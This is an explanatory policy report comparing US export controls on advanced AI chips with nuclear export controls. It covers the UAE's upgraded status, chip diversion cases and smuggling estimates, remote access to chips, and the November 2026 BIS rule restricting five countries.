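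When a country joins A:5, exporters can normally use the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) exception for buyers anywhere in that country. STA covers many controlled goods, including some military items, commercial satellites and equipment for oil production and civil nuclear power, as long as the parties make certain statements and keep records. For the UAE, BIS limited STA to recipients in a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740. The same list determines who can receive advanced chips without a license.

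| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips | STA | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| G42 and Core42, Emirati AI companies | No license | No | Expires April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No license | Yes | Restrictions on end users and end uses still apply |
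| Everyone else | License | No | Can ask BIS for approval |

For a shipment to qualify, BIS must have approved both the final recipient and every end user. Microsoft's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi could therefore receive H100s for its own data center without a license, and so could the defense ministry. The state oil company would need a license because it is a state-owned corporation, and so would a Dubai bank that wanted a few dozen chips for fraud detection. Under the diffusion rule's low-volume exception, the bank could have received up to 1,700 H100s a year without a license. The 2026 arrangement is therefore stricter for small buyers and far more generous to the companies BIS has named. The new rule sets no limit on how many chips an approved recipient can get.

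BIS attached an unusual condition to its approval of G42 and Core42. They must become US companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again to keep their status. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define "becoming a US company." It could mean reincorporating in the United States, moving the headquarters there or having American owners, and these would give Washington quite different degrees of control. BIS also promised to look favorably on license applications involving a third Emirati company, the investment firm MGX, but each export would still need a license.

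Other companies, including American ones that operate in the UAE, can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives no role to the Defense or Energy Department, both of which would have joined the annual review of the diffusion rule's limits. BIS said it would consider national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply with the rules and its record of complying. Morgan Lewis thinks companies that have already built security programs to satisfy earlier US licenses will probably set the standard.

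The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained the UAE's promotion far more fully than it had explained any country's place in Tier 1. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's standing as a Major Defense Partner, which Washington granted in September 2024, and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. The rule adds that Emirati investment in the United States exceeds $1 trillion, describes the UAE as a regional leader in trade controls, and notes that BIS has an export control officer there.

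Other governments can copy only some of this. A country could improve its trade controls and welcome an American officer, much as it could negotiate a 123 agreement, but it would have more trouble offering a trillion dollars of investment or a useful position in a war. The two governments had also agreed in May 2025 to cooperate on AI, with plans for a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi as part of a five-gigawatt cluster. The chip exemptions follow from that bargain, and BIS published no general standard that Saudi Arabia or Poland could use to claim the same treatment. Morgan Lewis nevertheless expects the rule to become the template for other Gulf and strategic partners.

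As with the nuclear list, the public had no opportunity to comment. The statute behind BIS's export rules exempts them from the usual requirements for advance notice and comment, and this rule took effect four days before it appeared in the Federal Register.

The new status could also make some investments in the United States easier. Foreign investors must sometimes notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews deals for security risks, before buying into an American company with sensitive technology. An investor eligible to receive that technology under STA can be exempt from the filing. Morgan Lewis thinks the government is likely to be the only Emirati investor to benefit for now, because BIS did not make G42 or Core42 eligible for STA.

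## Diversion through third countries

A rule that judges an export by its destination assumes that the shipping papers name the real destination, that the item stays there after delivery, and that the people using it are there too. But a smuggler can lie on the papers or move the goods to another country later, and a company that rents out computers can serve a customer abroad without falsifying papers or moving the hardware.

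The Energy Department, the NRC and BIS all rely on these assumptions, but the two nuclear agencies have much better ways than BIS of finding out when an assumption is wrong.

### Checks on nuclear goods after delivery

If an American manufacturer shipped a pressure vessel to a power plant in South Korea, there would be little point in lying about its destination and even less in trying to resell it. The vessel weighs hundreds of tons, few factories in the world can make one, and once it is installed, nobody can remove it without dismantling much of the plant.

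Fuel is easier to move, so governments back up the paperwork with promises and inspections. A 123 agreement includes promises on peaceful use and retransfer, and it generally lets the United States demand its material and equipment back if the partner sets off a nuclear explosive or abandons its safeguards agreement. IAEA inspectors count fuel assemblies, put seals and cameras on stored material, and compare what they find with the operator's records. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb (8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium). They aim to do so within about a month for fresh material that could go into a weapon with little processing.

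The United States has tracked its nuclear exports less well. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that officials trying to account for American highly enriched uranium abroad in 1993 had verified the location of 1,160 kg out of an estimated 17,500 kg.

Inspectors also learn little about spare parts and drawings, because they check nuclear material. For these items, the United States depends mostly on the exporter's reports and the recipient's promise not to pass them on.

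A buyer can misuse an item without moving it from its approved location. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. Canada and the United States had supplied the reactor and the heavy water for peaceful purposes, and both had been right about where they would go and who would use them.

### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan's network is the hardest case for nuclear export controls based on destination. In the 1970s, Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs from a Dutch company for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The designs helped Pakistan build its bomb, and Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

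A factory in Malaysia owned by Scomi Precision Engineering made thousands of centrifuge parts for Libya's order, under a contract arranged by Khan's associate in Dubai, B. S. A. Tahir. Scomi shipped the parts to Dubai and said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. The *BBC China*, a German-owned ship, was carrying some of the parts on to Libya in October 2003 when Western governments had it diverted to an Italian port, where officials removed the containers. Libya gave up its weapons program two months later.

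The shipments in this case did go to Dubai, but only for a short time. Safeguards hadn't exposed the trade either. Libya had belonged to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons since 1975 and had accepted IAEA inspections, but inspectors at the time spent most of their time on sites that governments had declared, and Libya had not declared its centrifuges. Since 1997 the IAEA has asked governments to accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and requires reports on exports of specified nuclear equipment.

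Part 110 and Part 810 did not cover most of the network's goods, because the goods had not come from the United States and the sellers were not American.

| Goods | Where the network got them | US rule if they had been American exports |
|---|---|---|
| Finished centrifuge parts | Malaysia and elsewhere | NRC specific license |
| Centrifuge designs | Originally the Netherlands | Energy Department specific authorization |
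| Ordinary aluminum, machine tools and other general-purpose equipment | Europe and Asia | BIS rules on dual-use goods |

The case is therefore poor evidence about whether the Energy Department or the NRC chose the right countries. No change to either agency's list could have stopped a Malaysian factory from selling to a trader in Dubai. If the centrifuge parts and designs had been American, the exporter would have needed approval to send them to any country, including France.

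General-purpose goods are a more serious weakness, since a factory that makes bicycles may need the same machine tools as one that makes centrifuges. In a separate case in 2003, Asher Karni, a trader in South Africa, ordered triggered spark gaps from a manufacturer in Massachusetts and named a hospital in Soweto as the user. Spark gaps are used in machines that break up kidney stones, but they can also help detonate a nuclear weapon. Karni sent them to Pakistan and later pleaded guilty in an American court. BIS rules classed the spark gaps as dual-use goods, so neither of the nuclear lists applied.

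Dubai and Malaysia were both transshipment points, and in 2003 neither the UAE nor Malaysia had a comprehensive export control law. A trader in either place could therefore defeat the purpose of several other countries' controls while doing ordinary business at home.

### Destinations of diversion concern

To address that weakness, BIS asked for public comments in February 2007 on creating a new Country Group C, called "destinations of diversion concern". The group would have listed places through which controlled goods were diverted to countries such as Iran, and exports to those places would have faced stricter licensing.

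The proposed criteria included how much cargo passed through a country, whether it had adequate export controls and whether its government was willing and able to help the United States stop illegal shipments. These criteria relate much more directly to the risk of diversion than the missile or chemical weapons concerns behind Groups D:3 and D:4. BIS named no countries, but the UAE was the obvious candidate, given Dubai's part in the Khan affair and its large trade with Iran.

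The UAE enacted its first export control law at the end of August 2007, six months after the notice. The threat of a listing probably helped, but the UN Security Council had also told all governments in 2004, after the Khan revelations, to adopt export controls, and the UAE wanted American help with a nuclear power program. The UAE did not set up the committee to run its controls until 2009.

BIS never issued a final rule, and Country Group C is still marked "reserved" in the regulations. Congress revived the phrase "destination of diversion concern" in the Iran sanctions law of 2010, which required the president to designate countries that let sensitive goods through to Iran, but no president appears to have designated one.

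An agency may well gain more by threatening to put a country on such a list than by doing it. A listing offends a government whose help American investigators need, and it burdens every honest buyer in the country. A threat does much less harm, but it becomes less effective if the agency never carries it out. The UAE, the most likely target in 2007, joined the favored Group A:5 in 2026. Malaysia and Singapore were among the five countries that BIS named for diversion risk later that year, this time for AI chips.

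### How many chips have reached China

AI chips are far easier to divert than reactor vessels. A server with eight H100s weighs about as much as two people and fits in a van. These servers look much alike, and thousands of legitimate buyers want them.

There is no official count of the chips that have reached China illegally. In October 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of chips would be smuggled that year, or plausibly the low thousands. It expected the trade to grow and become better organized. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (June 2025) judged that smuggling was probably large enough to significantly undermine the controls. It estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90 percent range of 20,000 to 800,000.

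The fullest estimate since then is in *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch put the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about a third of China's AI computing power. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one.

| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
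| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

Zakaria projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward, and Epoch used part of the CNAS method, so the three estimates are not independent.

Epoch estimated chip diversion from both the export end and the receiving end. For the export end, its researchers added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had described as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total because some allegations might be false and some chips might never have arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected cases. They assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion is detected, with a median of 25 percent, a figure they chose partly by looking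 at tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch also made an estimate from sales in China. Like CNAS, it multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips by the number each dealer sold. It estimated that there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. If 75 dealers sold 1,600 chips each, for example, the total would be 120,000 a year. After adding chips that bypassed the dealers, Epoch got a median estimate of 700,000 chips through 2025.

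The two medians are fairly close, which is mildly reassuring. But their ranges, 180,000 to 1.6 million and 230,000 to 2.3 million, are so wide that we would expect them to overlap. Epoch averaged the two estimates, and its combined range is narrower partly because averaging any two uncertain numbers reduces the uncertainty. The detection rate matters most, and there is no good way to observe it.

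Two sources also account for nearly 90 percent of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the alleged cases. Servers made by Super Micro account for about 141,000, and the Singaporean company Megaspeed for about 111,000. If the suspicions about Megaspeed were wrong, the known total would fall by almost two-fifths.

A September 2026 analysis of trade statistics in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, since the chips are legal to sell in China and importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. Such mismatches can also have innocent causes, such as different ways of recording goods in transit, and not every server contains controlled chips. Epoch called the pattern "consistent with" smuggling, and the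 figures support little more than that.

### Prosecutions in the United States and Singapore

In November 2026, the US Departments of Commerce and Justice said the government had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office (*Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed*, 2026).

The largest case began in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a California server maker, and two other people associated with the company. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that the three allegedly helped smuggle at least $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. The company is not a defendant and says it cooperated with investigators. According to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026), the three allegedly sold servers to an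 unnamed Southeast Asian company and arranged for their shipment to Chinese customers.

Epoch AI found that the indictment explicitly placed only $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers in China, from April and May 2025. Prosecutors also alleged that most of what the Southeast Asian company ordered ended up there, and said the company did not have room to store or use so many servers. A visit before the sale might have revealed the lack of room, but checking the country on the order form would not have.

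In a smaller case, Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Investigators seized more than $50 million of chips in the wider operation, and the department announced that two more businessmen had been taken into custody. Epoch counts only 1,776 H100-equivalents from Hao Global as having reached China, so dollar totals that include attempts can overstate how many chips got through.

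Prosecutors in Singapore allege that executives of the Aperia Group, a set of local technology companies, falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers it bought between November 2023 and February 2025. Chua (2026) reported in *Nvidia chips case* that the servers went to Singapore and then to Malaysia, and that they most likely contained items under US export controls. The charges are under Singaporean fraud law, so prosecutors don't have to enforce US export rules.

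Singapore charged three men in February 2025 and a fourth person in April 2026. It added fraud charges against four companies that July. In November it charged a director whose two companies had allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International, which brought the total charged to five people and six companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The investigation started with an anonymous tip.

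Singapore's government has also had to explain why so much of Nvidia's revenue seemed to come from such a small country. A minister told parliament in early 2025 that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue. AsiaOne reported that the rest of what Nvidia billed to companies there never entered the country. Billing addresses therefore don't reliably show where chips go, even when everyone involved is honest.

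### Malaysia's permit rule

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for high-performance American AI chips that leave the country, and exporters must notify the authorities before shipping them. The government imposed these rules under its Strategic Trade Act of 2010. Malaysia had no such law during the Khan affair.

The rule gives Malaysian officials a legal basis for stopping a shipment and punishing the exporter, but it is much less useful for finding shipments. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, noted that Malaysia requires no license to import AI chips and doesn't make data centers disclose their end users. Officials can't easily tell what is missing if they don't know what came in, which is why IAEA inspectors start with an inventory.

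In November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether any imported chips had been re-exported. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that the minister asked the United States for those names the next month, because Malaysian officials were struggling to enforce new rules without proper records of chip customers. American officials could have collected much of that information as a condition of export.

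Malaysian police have been investigating the alleged diversion of Nvidia AI chips since April 2025. The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026) described an inquiry into whether the country was a transit hub or local companies had acted as fronts.

### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company that owned large numbers of Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers. It is suspected of diverting chips to China because about 50,000 of its chips are unaccounted for. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from its founding in 2023 to November 2025, while Nvidia had cataloged Megaspeed equipment containing about 86,000. The remaining chips could be in China, but they could also be in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia didn't visit.

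The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to a statement from the Commerce and Justice departments, which referred to any criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

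In November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and related companies, seven in total, to the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods. The companies are in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and BIS will review their license applications with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny noted in *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) that BIS did not state in the rule that any chips had been diverted. Bot Mutiny also found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

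One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed says it cooperated with American inspections. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could settle the question of the missing 50,000 chips if outsiders can check the results.

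The public evidence establishes only that Megaspeed's chips may have been diverted and that BIS thinks the risk serious enough to cut off supply.

Relations between the three governments have been awkward. Singapore said it had received "limited information or assistance" from American officials in its own 2025 investigation, although the two countries had inspected Megaspeed together. Teoh reported that Malaysia's trade minister first said the company's local arm was not under investigation, and that three days later the ministry denied having cleared it. Each government had part of the information, whereas for nuclear material the IAEA provides all sides with a single inspector and a common set of records.

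### Remote access

A Chinese company can also use advanced chips without importing them. For example, a developer in Shanghai could rent 10,000 H100s in a Malaysian data center, upload its data, train a model over the internet and download the finished weights. The shipping papers would be accurate, and the chips would never have left the data center or changed owners, but their user would not be the one assumed when they were exported.

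Remote access means using chips from a distance. It is not smuggling, and Epoch AI left it out of its estimate because American rules in April 2026 generally allowed it, with limits on certain uses and customers. In November 2026, BIS began requiring a license for the largest arrangements.

The computing power serving Chinese customers from Malaysia could be comparable to the amounts in the smuggling estimates. People in the Malaysian industry told Teoh that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. If that half were used only for H100s, at about 1.5 kilowatts each including cooling, it could power roughly 470,000 of them. Many of the machines are surely ordinary servers, so the real number may be far lower. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of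 their services, which still allows a great deal of Chinese use.

Renting chips remotely is less worrying than smuggling them in some ways. The data center can keep records and close a customer's account, and a government with authority over the owner can order it to do so, whereas the United States permanently loses control of a chip once it is in China. But smuggled chips have to be transported and housed, while a remote customer can switch data centers within hours and leaves customs officers nothing to inspect.

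Enrichment services are a fairly close nuclear equivalent to renting computing power in a foreign data center. A utility that needs enriched uranium can send natural uranium to a plant in another country and pay to have it enriched, without owning centrifuges. Governments prefer this arrangement because it gives the customer's country less reason to build its own plant. They can accept it because enriched uranium is a physical material that has to cross a border, usually under an export license, and inspectors can count it when it arrives. A trained model is harder to control this way because it leaves the data center as a file.

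Nuclear knowledge, like computing, can be provided to another country without a shipment. If an American engineer gives controlled assistance to a reactor operator in an unlisted country by video call, Part 810 covers the call. If a foreign company sent its reactor data to American specialists and they sent back a core design, the specialists would need authorization, just as they would if they had mailed a manual.

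Part 810 covered remote use long before cloud computing because Congress wrote the law around what Americans do for foreign programs. BIS wrote its chip controls mainly around where an item goes, so a server in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even if every user is in Shanghai. The nuclear approach is difficult in another way, because officials rarely find out about a conversation unless someone reports it.

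### Would country caps have reduced diversion?

BIS never enforced the diffusion rule, so there is no direct evidence on whether its caps would have kept chips out of China. But the known diversion cases allow a comparison.

Malaysia's ordinary cap under the rule would have been equal to 50,000 H100s. Epoch puts the chips missing from Megaspeed's inventory at 111,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the cap. The Super Micro servers amount to nearly three times the cap. Some of these chips were exported before 2025 and wouldn't have counted, but the rule would have made diversion on this scale through a single company very difficult. Megaspeed could have tried to become a validated end user, but it would then have had to give BIS a count of its chips twice a year, and investigators later had trouble getting such a count.

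A cap could also have given local companies a reason to oppose smuggling. A chip smuggled out of Malaysia would have kept counting against the country's allowance until BIS learned that it had left, leaving fewer chips for honest Malaysian buyers. At present, those buyers lose nothing when a competitor's servers are smuggled out, at least until the US government responds.

The case against caps is that smugglers adapt. Under the low-volume exception, 30 buyers that appeared unrelated could together have received 51,000 H100s a year. The exception relied largely on buyers' own statements, and the Singaporean charges allege false statements to sellers. A smuggling network could also have moved to another country with an unused cap, or to a Tier 1 partner. Chips exported without a license, as Hao Global's were, would not have counted against any country's cap.

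Caps might even have created new customers for smuggled chips. If India had reached its cap while its companies still wanted more chips, they would have had a reason to pay extra for ones diverted from other countries.

The diffusion rule's caps would probably have prevented much of the undetected smuggling if it consists mostly of large orders through one or two companies, like the cases that dominate Epoch's count. If most of it instead goes through dealers who each handle a few hundred chips, the caps would have done little except send those dealers to different suppliers. Journalists have found many small dealers in China, though some of them may get their chips from the large diversions.

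The worldwide license requirement would probably have done more than the caps to prevent the large diversion cases. A company ordering $2.5 billion of servers would have had to tell BIS where it planned to put them, and officials could have asked to see the building. They could have done this without capping Malaysia's total chip purchases.

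## The withdrawal of the tiers and the November 2026 rule

On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of the diffusion rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. The agency promised a formal repeal followed by a replacement. It published both in a single document 18 months later.

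### Still in print

A press release can't amend a federal regulation, so the tiers, the country cap and the worldwide license requirement stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, and BIS had to publish a new rule to remove them. Kessler's instruction changed only how BIS would treat exporters who disregarded them. The government ordinarily has five years to seek penalties for an export violation, and a later under secretary could have withdrawn the instruction. The risk of a penalty was small for a shipment to France, since a court would have little sympathy for an agency that punished companies for relying on its own announcement.

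It was less clear which rules applied instead. The diffusion rule had replaced the 2023 chip controls' license requirement for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 with one for every country. Taken literally, BIS's promise to ignore the new requirement left no license requirement in force for chips going to Saudi Arabia. In practice, BIS acted much as if the 2023 list still applied.

| Buyer of 5,000 H100s, summer 2025 | Printed regulation | BIS practice |
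|---|---|---|
| French company in France | Certification, no license | No license |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | License, counted against the country cap | No license |
| Saudi company in Saudi Arabia | License, counted against the country cap | License, no cap |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | License, with a presumption of denial | Disputed until mid-2026 |

For large buyers, the administration replaced the tiers with individual deals and licenses. President Trump agreed to AI partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia in May 2025, and that November the Commerce Department authorized the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. The UAE's change of status in July 2026 grew out of the same relationship. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to case-by-case review for China in January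 2026, it limited total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what its maker shipped to customers for use in the United States. The diffusion rule had also used percentage limits for the largest cloud companies. An outside laboratory had to check each shipment before it left, and applicants had to give BIS a list of remote users who were in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies were based there.

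### The dispute over Chinese-owned companies abroad

The diffusion rule had moved the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad into the worldwide provision that BIS later said it would not enforce. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could therefore argue that it was free to buy chips without a license.

BIS rejected the argument in guidance issued on May 31, 2026. It reasoned that the requirement was older than the diffusion rule, so the promise of non-enforcement had never covered it. According to the legal commentary *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026), the promise applied only to destination-based controls, and only when no company based in D:5 or Macau was involved. BIS added that genuine data center operators who were otherwise following the rules did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already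 had.

Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) described an 18-month enforcement gap that might have let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, without licenses. Only about a year separated the two announcements. The outlet also cited a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether the gap had existed.

BIS's account of what it meant is the more convincing one. If it was treating the 2023 controls as still in force for Saudi Arabia, it had good reason to treat them as in force for Chinese subsidiaries too. But it was asking exporters to follow a version of the regulations that was no longer in print, and it took a year to tell them so plainly. That matters for any prosecution over sales made in the meantime, because a criminal conviction requires proof that the exporter broke the law willfully, though BIS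 can impose civil penalties without proving intent.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS released the replacement rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. Its regulation identifier number is 0694-AK50, and *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) gives its Federal Register citation. In the accompanying press release, BIS (2026) described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual because BIS itself issues the licenses.

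The timing of the rule suggests some haste. Johnson (2026) noted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned in a scandal that also involved Megaspeed, the Singaporean company suspected of diverting chips. C-Level Folha's *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições para comprar chips* (2026) pointed out that Trump was due to meet Chinese leader Xi Jinping within days. BIS issued the rule without first seeking comments, as the export control statute allows, and is accepting them until January 19, 2027.

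The rule made four main changes:

- It repealed most of the diffusion rule and restored the license requirements for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.
- It required a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States.
- It required a license for chips anywhere in the world that will go into a data center supplying large amounts of computing power to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau.
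- It made it harder for some foreign chip designers to show that their products are not AI chips.

The fourth change affects the factories that make and package chips. They must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data center chip unless they can show otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption for designers in places where AI chips require a license. A Singaporean designer that orders chips from a factory in Taiwan may now face more questions, even if none of the chips will go to Singapore.

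Poland, Switzerland and India gained the most from the repeal. All three were in Tier 2, and none is among the five. A Polish company, for example, can now buy 100,000 H100s for use in Poland without a license, provided it doesn't rent too many of them to Chinese customers.

Small buyers in the five countries are worse off than they would have been under the diffusion rule. Its low-volume exception would have let a Brazilian university order up to 1,700 H100s a year without applying for a license. Without that exception, the university needs a license even for its first server. In *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, Queiroz (2026) writes that the November 2026 rule could affect a supercomputer that Brazil's science ministry plans to build for about a billion reais and that may need thousands of advanced chips. The license requirement applies to both public institutions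 and private companies. However, BIS no longer caps the total it can license for Brazil.

### What remains of the diffusion rule

Two parts survive, according to Morrison Foerster. One is the license exception for manufacturing. Without it, the new requirement for Malaysia and Thailand would have disrupted factories that assemble and test electronics for American companies.

The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips made abroad. The new controls depend on it because most of these chips are made in Taiwan, and BIS could do little about a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia if its authority covered only chips exported from the United States.

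The license exceptions for Tier 1 and for small orders are gone, along with the country cap and the control on model weights. A developer can therefore send a closed model's weights abroad without the license that the diffusion rule would have required, however much computing power was used to train the model. BIS has focused on limiting access to the chips used to train such models.

### The limit on renting out chips

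BIS had long treated cloud computing as outside its rules. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new control leaves most of that position unchanged, because it regulates the chips and not the service. An exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that gives companies based in D:5 countries or Macau, or owned by companies there, access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. Under BIS rules, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. The control covers data centers "wherever located" and is aimed mainly at those outside arms-embargoed countries, although Johnson described it as applying to data centers in those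 countries.

At 15,800 TPP each, the threshold comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

It would be about 760 H100s, or 577 of AMD's MI325X. This is less than half of the 1,700 H100s a year that BIS had been willing to let a single Tier 2 company receive without a license. Running and cooling 760 H100s takes a little over one megawatt of power, while Malaysia alone has about 1,400 megawatts of data center capacity.

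The threshold is also far below what a developer needs to train a leading model. The diffusion rule's control on model weights began at 10²⁶ operations. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform that many. The low threshold lets BIS examine an arrangement long before it becomes dangerous, and BIS will review applications case by case. It also covers substantial use of finished models, which BIS mentions alongside training.

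Suppose a Malaysian operator owns 5,000 H100s and rents 700 of them, about 11.1 million TPP, to a company in Shanghai. This arrangement needs no license. Renting the company another 100 would raise the total to about 12.6 million, and the operator would have to get a license before agreeing, because BIS treats the change in use as a transfer even though no chips leave the building.

BIS adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work between them, so the operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between two such sites. BIS also doesn't apply its usual allowance for foreign products with only a small share of American content, so building the chips into a foreign server doesn't avoid the limit either.

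A customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and the links between separate companies' data centers are slow. It would work much better for running a finished model, since each data center can answer its own share of the requests. The control will therefore probably limit the size of the clusters that Chinese companies rent more than the total number of chips they use.

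BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, because it doesn't consider them the same kind of threat. To use the exemption, an operator will have to know what its customers are doing, because a recommender system can run on the same chips as a chatbot.

Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements of this kind "contestable". Operators have a good argument from the 2009 opinion for ordinary commercial rentals, but BIS had warned since May 2025 that a license could be needed for chips used to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programs.

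### Why these five countries

BIS said it chose the five because chips sent there ran a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The public evidence is strongest for Singapore and Malaysia, where the Aperia and Megaspeed investigations are centered. Some of the Megaspeed companies that BIS put on the Entity List are in Thailand. Bloomberg reported as early as July 2025 that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand.

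Neither investigation centers on Indonesia, and Brazil is far from the trade they describe. Queiroz found that BIS named no Brazilian company and gave no specific evidence of diversion in Brazil, and called the listing preventive. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) proposed that the most likely explanation was TikTok's planned large data center, under construction at the port of Pecém in the northeast. TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, is one of the companies BIS most wants to keep away from large clusters of advanced chips.

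If Pecém is the reason, a country listing was a clumsy response. The concern would be who uses the chips, which the new data center control already addresses everywhere, including Brazil. The exemption for recommender systems might cover much of what TikTok does. A license requirement for the whole country lets BIS examine the project a second time, but it also makes every Brazilian bank and university apply.

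The Secretary of Commerce can add a country to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, further license requirements and a lower status in the export control system. In 2007 BIS proposed a group of destinations of diversion concern but never adopted it. The five countries now on the list are, in effect, the first members of such a group for AI chips.

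### The headquarters test

BIS now uses the headquarters test in opposite directions. A Chinese headquarters brings a license requirement with it to every country, while an American headquarters removes the requirement in the five. Here is how that works for a company buying H100s for its own use:

| Company's headquarters | Data center in Brazil | Data center in Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No license, but reports to BIS | No license |
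| France | License | No license |
| Brazil | License | No license |
| China | License | License |

The French company is worse off than it was under the diffusion rule. As a Tier 1 company, it could have sought universal validated end user status, which would have let it build in Brazil without a license for each shipment. It now needs a license, while an American competitor building in Brazil only has to ensure that the seller files its reports. Queiroz describes these as monthly reports on the chips, their computing power and everyone involved in the sale.

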